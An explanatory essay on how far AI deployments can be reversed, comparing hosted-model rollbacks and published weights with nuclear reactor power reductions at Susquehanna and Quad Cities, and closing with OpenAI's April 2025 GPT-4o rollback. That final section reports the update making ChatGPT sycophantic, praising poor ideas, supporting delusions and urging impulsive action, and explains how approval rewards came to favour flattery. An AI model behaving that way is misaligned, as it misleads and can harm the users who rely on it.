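# Reversing an AI deployment: model rollbacks, published weights and user dependence

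## What it means to reverse a deployment step

Deploying an AI model means putting a trained model into use, which developers usually do in stages. A company may open a new model to a few hundred testers, then to paying customers and then to everyone. Along the way it may let the model search the web, run programs or edit a customer's files. A step up is any increase in how widely people use the model or in what it is allowed to do, and a step down reverses such an increase. Companies usually step down because a fault has come to light, and how much of the earlier situation they can restore depends heavily on the kind of step they are reversing.

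When a start-up test fails at a nuclear plant, the operators can lower the reactor's power to a level at which earlier tests went well. When an update in April 2025 made the chatbot ChatGPT flatter its users, its developer, OpenAI, put them back on the previous version. The switch took around 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). If a developer has published a model as a file and several thousand people have downloaded it, the developer can delete the file from its own site, but the downloaded copies will go on working.

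### Hosted models and open weights

The published file holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. To produce an answer, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights through a long series of calculations, so the same text can get a different answer if the weights change. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The files can be smaller than one might expect. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger of two published models at about 117 billion parameters (the weights and a few related numbers), in a file of 60.8 GiB, or roughly 65 gigabytes. The smaller model's file is 12.8 GiB, and the model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

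A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface, and the weights stay with the provider. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

How far a provider can reverse a deployment depends on what it can still do after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists a host's powers to monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that a host can change the model behind its interface without notice, whereas someone who runs a local copy can keep the same version for as long as they like.

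Some developers publish a model's weights and also serve the model through their own interface. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did both with its v3 model. It could return users of its service to an earlier version, but it could not roll back the copies people had downloaded.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, arrange the ways of sharing a model on a scale from private use, through access by programming interface, to full publication of weights, data and code. A provider can move back and forth along the closed part of that scale. It can also publish the weights later, but it cannot then close the model again, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

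### Stepping up in stages

In a staged rollout, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users first and enlarges the share as evidence comes in. Google's engineers call the partial release a canary. In the procedure that Google's *Canarying Releases* describes, engineers send a small share of live traffic to the new version and leave the rest on the old one as a control. They compare the two on a few measures of trouble for users, such as the rate of failed requests. If the new version does markedly worse, they pause and roll back. In Google's worked example, the new version fails 20 percent of the requests it receives, so releasing it to 5 percent of traffic causes 1 percent of all requests to fail, rather than the 20 percent that would fail in a full release.

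Sending only a small slice of traffic to a new version makes its faults harder to detect. An error rate of 1 percent is hard to see in the totals, so engineers have to break the figures down by version, and a sample that is too small or too brief may miss faults that only certain requests trigger. Detection is probably harder for chatbots than for ordinary web services, because a flattering or subtly wrong answer doesn't return an error code that a program can count, as a failed web request does.

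Power ascension, the staged increase of a reactor's power during testing, is a more formal version of the same idea. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) recommends raising power in discrete steps, with major tests at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. The increase stops at hold points until designated people have approved the results. Each test has an acceptance criterion, a condition written beforehand that the result must meet. The procedures, which are written before startup, also include instructions for reducing power if measurements suggest that pipes or other components might reach their structural limits.

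Developers of open-weight models can also release in stages, but only before they publish the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that they start with a hosted or otherwise restricted release and publish the weights last, once enough time has passed without substantial harm.

### Holding, rolling back and retiring

"Pulling" a model can mean several things, with quite different effects on the people who already use it.

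Holding means not taking the next step up, so current users keep the model but nobody new gets it. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it postponed the launch of an open-weight model, planned for the following week, to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," its chief executive Sam Altman wrote, as Gizmodo (2025) reported. The company published the weights on 5 August, so the hold delayed the release by roughly three weeks. Holding does not affect use that has already begun, so if a model released to 5 percent of users has a fault, those users remain exposed to it.

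A rollback returns users of a hosted model to a fallback version, which is an earlier version that the provider has kept ready to take over. The provider also needs enough computers to run it for everyone. Users keep the service but lose whatever the newer version did better.

Retirement permanently ends access to a model, usually because a newer one replaces it, so it generally moves users forward to a model they don't know. *Model deprecations*, the public schedule from Claude's maker Anthropic, distinguishes deprecated models, which still work but are due to be retired, from retired models, for which every request fails. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Programmers can normally keep using a fixed version of a software library for years, but *When the Model Retires* (2026) notes that they cannot do this with a hosted model.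 Shutdowns can also be large. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4, to shut down on 23 October 2026.

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it could restore a retired model, but its customers could not.

When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, its only option is to hold the release, and it can do that only until the day of publication. OpenAI's Aidan Clark said of the company's postponed open-weight model, "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

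### Four measures of reversibility

Reversibility is a matter of degree, and four quantities describe it: time to detect, time to restore, exposure and residual effect.

Time to detect runs from when the faulty version first reaches users until the provider concludes that something is wrong. It can easily be the longest part of the episode. In an April 2026 account of faults in its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic wrote that it began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests also did not initially reproduce the problems. Separate changes had affected different portions of traffic at different times, and together they looked like a vague, general decline.

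Time to restore runs from the provider's conclusion until the last user is back on the earlier version.

Exposure is the amount of use that the faulty version receives before the provider withdraws it. To calculate it, divide the episode into equal periods. For each period *t*, multiply the share of traffic on the faulty version, *s*(*t*), by the number of users, *N*(*t*), and add up the results:

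*E* = Σ *s*(*t*) × *N*(*t*)

If each period is one day, *E* is measured in user-days. A service with a million daily users that sends 5 percent of its traffic to a faulty version for ten days accumulates 500,000 user-days, the same as sending all its traffic there for half a day. A small first stage therefore gives the provider more time to notice a fault, but slow detection can cancel the whole advantage.

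The share of requests affected has to go inside the sum because it changes over time. One episode of degraded service at Anthropic affected 16 percent of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour of 31 August 2025, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Applying that hour's share to the whole episode would overstate the number of requests affected.

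Exposure also measures the amount of use, not the number of people affected. Suppose a provider assigns each request to a version at random, and 5 percent go to the faulty one. Someone who sends 20 requests then has a 64 percent chance of getting the faulty version at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the provider assigns whole accounts instead, only 5 percent of users get the faulty version, but they get it on every request. Exposure is about the same in both cases.

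Residual effect is whatever still differs from the earlier state after the step down is complete. The other three measures don't always determine it, as a hypothetical example shows.

An AI assistant might serve 200,000 bookkeepers who each use it eight hours a day. An update sent to all of them makes its replies long-winded. The provider takes four working days to recognize the problem and restores the old version on the fifth, which reaches all users that evening. The replies are then short again, and hardly anything else has changed.

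Some months later, another update lets the assistant enter transactions in clients' ledgers without asking, and a fault makes it put 2 percent of them in the wrong account. This time the provider has released the update to only 10 percent of users. The provider notices the fault within two hours and restores the old version 15 minutes later. If the assistant makes 20 entries an hour for each user, it has made 900,000 entries by then, including 18,000 wrong ones that the rollback does not correct.

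| | Long-winded replies | Misfiled ledger entries |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 4 working days | 2 hours |
| Time to restore | 1 working day | 15 minutes |
| Exposure | 8,000,000 user-hours | 45,000 user-hours |
| Residual effect | Some lost time and annoyance | 18,000 wrong entries among 900,000 |

Measured by time alone, the ledger update is far easier to reverse, and its exposure is about half a percent of the other's. But someone still has to find the errors. Checking every entry at one minute each would take 15,000 hours, assuming the provider recorded which version made which entry. The ledger update is harder to undo than the time suggests because it granted the power to make entries, which stay until someone changes them, while a reply that nobody acts on leaves little behind.

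These measures start to fail once weights are published. Bengio and colleagues state that no method exists for rolling back every copy, so time to restore has no finite value and exposure can keep accumulating indefinitely. Tse and colleagues observe that the developer can no longer see who is using the model or for what, so it cannot calculate the exposure to date either.

Rolling back a hosted model can also become impossible, though later. According to its schedule, Anthropic told customers on 14 April 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June. A customer who moved to the replacement in May and found it worse could still go back, but only until the June retirement date. The provider faces a similar limit because a fallback version occupies computers that newer models need. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones.

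A provider can usefully reverse a deployment step if it can do so before exposure grows too large and if what remains afterwards is tolerable. Which kinds of deployment step can be reversed in this way, and for how long?

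## How a nuclear plant reduces power when a test fails

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators slow this reaction, and so lower the power, by pushing rods of neutron-absorbing material into the core. The plant has already run acceptably at the lower power level, so operators can return to it much as OpenAI returned to an earlier model version in its April 2025 rollback. They can reach that level quickly, but they can rely on it only because the plant's owner has done a good deal of work beforehand.

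### Preparing the way down

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes that work in Regulatory Guide 1.68, its guide to start-up testing. The guide isn't binding, so an owner may use another method that satisfies the underlying regulations. The 2013 version is still current, according to the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* list, updated in February 2026. NRC staff reviewed the guide in 2023 and found no problems with its technical content, but planned to merge it with related guides.

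The crew first tests the pumps, valves and electrical systems, before there is any fuel in the reactor. It then loads the fuel, starts the chain reaction and runs a set of tests at low power, normally below 5 percent. In two of these tests, the crew times how fast the control rods enter the core in an emergency shutdown and checks the systems that cool the core afterwards. An owner who follows the guide therefore tests shutdown and cooling while the reactor is producing very little heat. The NRC also advises owners to arrange the tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

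The major tests begin at about 25 percent power, and engineers predict the results for each power level beforehand. The NRC wants them to base these predictions on the plant's actual condition rather than on the deliberately pessimistic figures they use to analyze accidents. A pessimistic prediction would allow such a wide margin that a reading could be quite wrong for that plant and still fall within it.

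At each power level, the crew measures the reactor's heat output and calibrates the neutron instruments to match. They also check for leaks, unexpected radioactivity and vibration. Before the power is raised again, engineers extrapolate from the measurements to estimate how close the fuel would come to its limits if the power overshot.

Automatic trips limit how far the power can overshoot by shutting the reactor down when the neutron level passes a set value. For the first start of the chain reaction, the crew puts these trips at their lowest setting, roughly 5 to 20 percent of full power. Just before each later rise, the crew resets them to no more than 20 percent beyond the next level, or lower if the plant's own technical limits are stricter. If the next level is 50 percent and the margin is a fifth of that, the trip is set at 60 percent. If a fault then sent the power climbing during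 the tests at 50 percent, the trip would shut the reactor down well below full power. The engineers extrapolate up to the trip setting before each rise, so they have already checked the worst case that the trip allows.

At each hold point, management has to approve any further rise in power. For pressurized-water reactors, which keep the water in the core from boiling, the NRC asks for hold points at least at about 25, 50 and 75 percent of full power. For boiling-water reactors, where the core makes the steam that drives the turbine, owners set the hold points at suitable combinations of power and water flow.

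The guide instructs operators to reduce power if vibration might push a component to its structural limit, even if nothing has broken. Fast-flowing steam can shake pipes and the parts inside the reactor vessel, and it can also create sound waves that shake them harder. The owner has to show that the component is strong enough before operators raise the power again.

### Susquehanna's 2008 uprate

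Owners of older plants go through a similar process when they want an uprate, an increase in power beyond what the original licence allowed. The NRC licensed Unit 1 of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, a boiling-water reactor, for 3,293 megawatts of heat in 1982. By 2008 the limit was 3,489 megawatts, and the plant's operator, PPL, wanted to raise it to 3,952, an increase of about 13 percent according to the NRC's evaluation of the request.

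At higher power, a reactor produces more steam, and the steam moves faster. Engineers worried most about the steam dryer, a large steel assembly near the top of the reactor vessel that removes water droplets from the steam before it goes to the turbine. The dryer isn't a safety system, but pieces that break off can travel into safety equipment. Dryers at another plant, Quad Cities, had cracked after an uprate a few years earlier.

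*Susquehanna Steam Electric Station Unit 1 Operating License No. NPF-14* (McKinney, 2008) contains the test procedures that PPL sent to the regulator. Each step above the old limit of 3,489 megawatts was to be about 3.5 percent of that limit, or 122 megawatts. The first two steps took the reactor to 3,611 and then to 3,733 megawatts. A new plant goes up by about 25 percent of full power at a time, in a range where other plants of the same type have usually run before. PPL's steps were about a seventh of that size, and they took the reactor into a range where it had never run.

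Strain gauges on the dryer measured how much the metal stretched as it vibrated. The licence set an acceptance criterion for these readings, called Level 1. If a reading exceeded it at any step up to 3,733 megawatts, PPL had to do the following:

1. Return the reactor to a power level at which the readings met the criterion.
2. Resolve the discrepancy and document that the dryer was still structurally sound.
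3. Send that documentation to the NRC before raising the power any further.

Above 3,733 megawatts the same duties applied, but the limit was on readings from gauges on the main steam pipes.

The licence did not name the level to which the reactor had to return, so PPL would have found it by measurement. It might have been one step down or several. The licence set a level for another test, in which PPL had to show at 3,733 megawatts that losing one of the pumps in the water supply would not cut off the reactor's feedwater completely. PPL had to run this test within two weeks of reaching 3,733 megawatts and before going any higher. If the test failed, PPL had to deal with the failure before it could continue to run the unit above 3,489 megawatts, two steps down.

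Within PPL, the vice president for nuclear operations controlled the important transitions. The shift supervisor logged each hold, such as the 3,489-megawatt limit on power, and it stayed in force until a signed step in the procedure lifted it. PPL also needed the NRC's permission to loosen the Level 1 criterion, the step size or the method behind the stress limits. A company whose reactor has just come close to failing a test has a reason to reconsider the limit, and this rule prevented PPL from loosening it alone. The condition was still not entirely clear to the people who had to apply it, and in late February 2008 PPL was waiting for the NRC to clarify its wording.

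PPL also found a way to imitate the steam flow at full uprated power without raising the reactor to that power. Steam leaves the reactor through four main pipes, and operators could push more steam through three of them by closing a valve on the fourth. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *Susquehanna Replacement Steam Dryer Updated Stress Analysis at Extended Power Uprate Conditions* (2009) reports that the dryer met all its acceptance limits during the 2008 tests, with enough margin for the full uprate. The dryer readings therefore never triggered the return to lower power. Unit 1 later reached its full 3,952 megawatts, according to Reliable Plant's *PPL's Susquehanna Unit 1 now the nation's largest boiling water reactor*.

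Susquehanna is good evidence of how carefully a plant can plan a power reduction, but it provides little evidence of how well one works, because PPL didn't have to reduce power on account of the dryer.

### What a power reduction leaves behind

Lowering the power slows the splitting of atoms almost at once, but the fragments of atoms that have already split remain in the fuel. These fission products are radioactive, and they keep giving off heat as they decay. The amount depends on how long the reactor ran and at what power, because that determines how many fragments there are. A standard approximation, which appears in BYU's *Lecture 17 notes*, gives the heat after a complete shutdown as a fraction of the earlier power:

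*P*/*P*₀ = 0.066 [*t*⁻⁰·² − (*t* + *T*)⁻⁰·²]

Here *P*₀ is the power before the shutdown, *t* is the number of seconds since the shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The first term gives the heat from a reactor that had been running forever. The second term subtracts the heat of the fission products that the reactor didn't make because it had run for only *T* seconds.

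For a reactor that has run at full power for a year and has been off for one day, *t* is 86,400 and *T* is 31,536,000. The first term is 0.1030 and the second is 0.0316. Multiplying their difference by 0.066 gives 0.0047, or 0.47 percent of full power. If the reactor had run for only three days, the second term would be 0.0780 and the result about 0.16 percent. At a reactor of Susquehanna's uprated size, these results correspond to nearly 19 megawatts of heat after the year-long run and 6.5 megawatts after the three-day run.

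| Time since shutdown | After a year at full power | After three days at full power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.07% | 0.74% |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 0.03% |

In the first hour, the running time makes only a modest difference, because most of the heat comes from short-lived fission products that build up quickly in any reactor. A week later, the reactor that ran for a year gives off about eight times as much heat as the one that ran for three days. The formula is rough but accurate enough for this purpose. Hokkaido University (2025) compared it with a simulation that tracked 1,300 kinds of fission product, including a case in which the reactor had run for only 2.65 days, and found good agreement over the first ten days.

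Even at half a percent, the heat builds up unless the cooling systems remove it. If they fail soon after a shutdown, the core can reach dangerous temperatures within hours or days. A reactor therefore depends on working equipment even when it is shut down, which is why the crew tests that equipment at low power.

Xenon causes a different problem. Iodine-135, a common fission product, decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of about six and a half hours, and xenon-135 absorbs neutrons more strongly than any other known substance. While the reactor runs steadily, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When operators reduce the power, the iodine already in the fuel keeps producing xenon at nearly the old rate, but there are fewer neutrons to destroy it. The xenon builds up, peaks after about 11 hours and settles at a new level after about 50 hours. Until then, the operators have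 to compensate for the changing xenon level to keep the power steady. After a complete shutdown, they may be unable to restart the reactor for a day or two.

Xenon can also make it dangerous to raise power again quickly. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators lowered the power of Reactor 4 for a test, and it fell much further than they intended, partly because of xenon. They pulled out most of the control rods to raise it again. This and other actions left the reactor unstable, and a power surge destroyed it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's start-up tests for pressurized-water reactors include a test of xenon control at 75 to 85 percent power.

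Fission products accumulate as a reactor runs, much as users' dependence on an AI model grows with use, so the same reduction in power leaves more fission products behind if it comes later. The NRC's guide advises owners to keep power production, and with it the stock of fission products, to a minimum during the tests so that they can repair faults in design or construction more easily. The guide doesn't explain why repairs would be easier, but the likely reason is that people can work longer and closer to equipment that is less radioactive.

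The advice partly conflicts with another aim of the tests. The NRC wants them to last long enough for equipment to reach its normal temperatures and pressures, because new components often fail early and owners would rather discover those failures during testing. A shorter test leaves less to clean up if something is wrong, but it is also less likely to reveal the problem. This matters a great deal for metal fatigue, which cracks a part only after a very large number of small vibrations.

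### The Quad Cities steam dryers

The Quad Cities plant in Illinois has two boiling-water reactors. In December 2001 the NRC allowed the owner, Exelon, to increase their output by 17.8 percent, which raised Unit 2's permitted output from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts of heat. NRC (2003), the report on the agency's special inspection of Unit 2, records and dates what followed.

During a shutdown in February 2002, Exelon added 22 perforated plates to Unit 2's steam dryer so it would remove more water. It then spent nine days in March testing the reactor at increasing power. The main sign of the dryer's condition was moisture carryover, the percentage of liquid water left in the steam, which stayed at about 0.03 percent for nearly three months. In late May the plant's chemists began measuring it monthly instead of weekly.

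On 8 June carryover jumped to 0.30 percent, and the reactor's power, pressure and water level began to shift unexpectedly. The staff concluded that the dryer was probably deteriorating, but they did not cut the power to its old level of 2,511 megawatts until 20 June, when carryover reached 0.74 percent. Carryover then fell back to about 0.30 percent, still ten times the normal figure.

The reactor ran at reduced power for three more weeks. On 7 July an alarm indicated leakage from a main steam line, and on 11 July the staff found large differences in flow between the lines. Fragments of the dryer had entered at least one of them. Exelon could no longer be sure that the safety systems would work, so it shut the unit down that day. Running at lower power had reduced the force of the steam and may have slowed the damage, but it did not stop the broken plate from coming apart.

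The plate was a quarter of an inch thick, and the faster steam had made it vibrate at its natural frequency until it failed from fatigue. Exelon replaced it with a half-inch plate and brought the reactor back to uprated power on 23 July. Carryover returned to 0.03 percent and stayed there until the following spring.

The second failure was harder to recognize. Carryover rose to 0.05 percent in mid-April 2003, and a sample on 1 May gave 0.317 percent. The chemists attributed most of this to radioactive antimony, which had contaminated the sample after a sudden shutdown in April, and they expected the readings to fall. The next day's sample gave 0.16 percent, which seemed to confirm this, but by 8 May carryover had climbed to about 0.20 percent. Operators shut the reactor down that day to repair valves. Exelon could have inspected the dryer then, but it postponed the inspection until the next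 outage that was long enough. It did set a written limit, under which operators would cut the power to 2,511 megawatts or below if two samples showed carryover above 0.35 percent.

They did so on 28 May, the day a second sample confirmed a reading of 0.41 percent. In 2002, without such a limit, the cut came 12 days after the staff first suspected the dryer. The written limit seems to have made the decision much faster once the readings reached it. However, the limit was more than ten times the normal reading, so the reactor ran at uprated power for 17 days after the valve repairs with a dryer already under suspicion. The NRC's inspectors also noticed that Exelon had set no limit on how fast carryover could rise, although its own evaluation tied the risk of failure to the rate of change.

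The evaluation had another weakness. Engineers at the plant assumed any new damage would resemble the 2002 damage, which Exelon had repaired, so they did not expect large pieces to come loose. Engineers at Exelon's headquarters thought the dryer might be failing in a new way. The two groups talked many times before approving the evaluation, but according to the inspectors, they had not explored this disagreement.

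After the reduction returned the reactor to its old power, carryover settled at about 0.20 percent. The normal level for the modified dryer was 0.03 percent, and the dryer was badly broken. A quick comparison with the plant's history would have made the reading look acceptable, because Unit 2 had run at about 0.20 percent or lower from 1999 to 2001, before Exelon added the perforated plates.

Exelon shut the unit down on 11 June and looked inside. NRC (2004) describes cracks about 90 inches long that went through the dryer's outer hood, along with detached braces and cracked tie bars. (The 2003 inspection report gives the length of the main crack as nine feet.) The part that Exelon had strengthened the year before was sound. Even with the reactor open, nobody could say precisely how much of the damage dated from the uprate. The rules had not required visual inspections of the dryer in the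 preceding years, so no one knew whether it had already begun to crack.

A few months later, in late October 2003, the operators of Unit 1 saw the same symptoms and reduced the power to the old level. As at Unit 2, carryover fell but stayed higher than they expected. They shut the reactor down on 12 November and found that a piece of the dryer, about 6.5 by 9 inches and half an inch thick, was missing. An extensive search failed to find it. Marks on a pump's impeller suggested that the metal had passed through the pump, and Exelon concluded that it had ended up at the bottom of the reactor vessel. The vibration had also damaged a relief valve and supports on the main steam pipes.

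Exelon made the repairs and assessed whether Unit 1 could run safely with the loose metal inside. It restarted the reactor on 29 November and planned to decide before the next refuelling whether to search further. The NRC considered it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a plant from shutting down safely. The loose metal was therefore tolerable, but returning to 2,511 megawatts had not removed it.

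The extra fission products from the uprate were trivial by comparison. Reducing power from 2,957 to 2,511 megawatts removes 446 megawatts of fission power. Even if the reactor had run at the higher level for a year, the surplus decay heat one day after the reduction would have been about 2 megawatts, according to the decay heat formula. That is less than a thousandth of what the reactor was still producing. Unlike a crack, which remains until someone repairs it, this heat would also have faded on its own.

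Exelon later fitted Unit 2 with a redesigned dryer that carried strain gauges, pressure sensors and vibration instruments. It also changed its plan for raising power. The start-up procedure attached to Exelon's *Commitments and Plans Related to Extended Power Uprate Operation* (2005) has 41 test conditions, with a 24-hour hold at 2,511 megawatts and eight higher levels, most of them about 63 megawatts apart. If a carryover reading exceeded 0.1 percent during these tests (the limit in 2003 had been 0.35 percent), the operators would return to the power level at which they had taken the sample and stay there until they had a second result. Exelon also agreed to return voluntarily to the old power level if the NRC's managers were dissatisfied with its analysis and it could not settle their concerns within 14 days.

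Exelon promised that at any sign of damage to a dryer, it would cut power at least to the level before the uprate and then investigate, shutting the reactor down early if necessary. Under this plan the cut was a first response, which is about all it had been in 2002 and 2003. A nuclear plant can return to its earlier power level, and the operators at Quad Cities did so on all three occasions, which reduced the load on the damaged metal. Exelon still had to shut the reactors down to repair it.

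## How OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a faulty update to GPT-4o, which was then the default model in ChatGPT. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so a provider that has kept the old weights can send users' requests back to a version that works as it did before. OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to switch back, and none of its tests before the launch had measured it.

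### How a provider switches between versions

A provider serves a model to the public by loading copies of the model's weights onto many machines. Other machines can run other versions at the same time. Routing software sends each request to one version, so engineers move users between versions by changing the routing rules. Two versions may run side by side for weeks. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models in August 2026, it left the July versions running in Codex, its programming tool, according to the safety report for that release, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

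Routing also makes small trials possible, including canary releases like Google's and A/B tests, which compare how users respond to the two versions.

A rollback takes longer if few machines are free to run the old version. Suppose a provider has 1,000 machines running the new version at full load and 100 spare ones. It can load the old weights onto the spare machines and move a tenth of its users to them. That frees 100 of the original machines, which it can convert for the next tenth. Moving everyone takes ten rounds, or 20 hours if each round takes two hours.

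Reallocating capacity can also cause failures. OpenAI (2026) describes an incident on 10 February 2026, when one group of machines running GPT-5.2 for paying customers had not fully recovered its capacity after an earlier reallocation. Demand exceeded the remaining capacity, and conversations failed at an elevated rate for about 105 minutes. While fixing this, engineers briefly assigned some incompatible capacity to the service, which caused further errors. OpenAI had similar risks in mind in April 2025, when it took around 24 hours to complete the rollback so that it could keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

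A provider can act faster by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This changes the model's behavior without changing its weights, so the provider doesn't have to deploy a different version. It only partly fixes the problem, because the instructions must counteract tendencies that training has built into the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

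### How the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic model may exploit the quirks of human raters instead of giving them better answers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that after the April update, ChatGPT praised almost any idea users brought to it and even supported delusions. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI added that the model had validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

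The problem came from how OpenAI trained the update. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it further on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

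The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model writes two answers:

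| | Primary signal | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If user approval counts for 10 percent of the total score, the frank answer scores 0.76 and the flattering answer scores 0.54. The flattering answer scores higher once approval counts for more than 37.5 percent. If OpenAI separately tested three changes that each added ten percentage points to approval's share, the frank answer would still score higher in every test, because approval would count for only 20 percent. Together, the three changes would raise approval's share to 40 percent, and training would begin to favor flattery.

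OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It was less sure about the role of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### What OpenAI checked before launch

OpenAI tested the new version in four ways. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked with the model to judge how it felt to use, in what they informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly covered harm that malicious users might do and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and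 patterns of use.

None of these checks tracked sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the company's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophantic behavior. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The offline test results generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. However, OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to do well in an A/B test that counted those ratings, even if its answers were no better.

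Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favorable numbers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The warning was vague, and a company that canceled every update someone found slightly off would probably release very few, but OpenAI could have delayed this one for a few days while the testers worked out which conversations bothered them and why.

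### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its *Model Release Notes* that day, the company announced better problem-solving in science and mathematics and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive.

Over the next two days, staff monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they had expected. CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* reports that Altman said publicly that day that recent updates had made it "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began the rollback on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Altman announced on Tuesday that all free users had returned to the earlier version overnight and that paying users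 would follow later in the day.

The time to detect was therefore about three days, and the time to restore was about two. OpenAI gave dates but few exact times, so the exposure estimates in the table assume that each period began and ended at midday and that traffic moved at a steady rate during the rollout and the rollback.

| Period | Share of traffic on the faulty version | Exposure in days of full traffic |
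|---|---|---|
| Thursday to Friday | Rising from none to all | 0.5 |
| Friday to Sunday | All | 2 |
| Sunday to Monday | All | 1 |
| Monday to Tuesday | Falling from all to none | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4 |

More than a third of users' exposure to the update came after OpenAI had recognized the fault. The new system prompt was in place for most of that time, so the answers were probably less sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't publish any measurement of how much the prompt helped.

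Converting these four days into users requires a figure for ChatGPT's audience. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many of them would not have used it every day. If the average person used it on *d* days a week, spread evenly over the week, the exposure in user-days was:

*E* = 4 × 500 million × *d*/7

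This gives about 290 million user-days if people used ChatGPT one day a week, 860 million if they used it on three days and 2 billion if they used it daily. The number of people who used the faulty version at least once varies less, and would have been between roughly 290 million and 500 million. Someone who used ChatGPT on only one day that week had about a four in seven chance of getting the faulty version, and a daily user was almost certain to get it.

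These figures are too high to the extent that people used other models. Paying customers could choose another model, and ChatGPT moved free users to a smaller one when they reached their GPT-4o limit. But the audience may have been larger than 500 million. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says ‘10% of the world now uses our systems’*, quoted Altman as claiming that a tenth of the world used OpenAI's systems "a lot". That would be about 800 million people, which would raise each estimate by 60 percent.

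### Comparison with power ascension

The update and a reactor's start-up both began with a small step and ended at full scale, but they differed in most other respects.

| | Power ascension | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Size of steps | About 25 percent of full power at a new plant | A small trial, then everyone within about a day |
| Hold points | Management approves each further rise | OpenAI describes none between the trial and full release |
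| Prediction | Engineers predict the results at each power level | OpenAI expected a fairly subtle change |
| Measurement | Instruments track known dangers, such as vibration | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Reason to step down | Written criteria and automatic trips | Staff judgment, with no written criterion described |
| Way down | The crew tests shutdown and cooling at low power | OpenAI had an earlier version available and restored it in about 24 hours |

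Holding the update at 5 percent of traffic would have considerably reduced users' exposure, because the faulty version would have taken 80 days to handle as much traffic as in four days of full release. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and took the results as a reason to go ahead. A longer trial would have helped only if the company had measured something besides users' approval. Engineers at the Susquehanna nuclear plant had gauges on the steam dryer to measure the vibration they feared. OpenAI's staff also knew about the danger of sycophancy, but they had not yet built a launch test for it.

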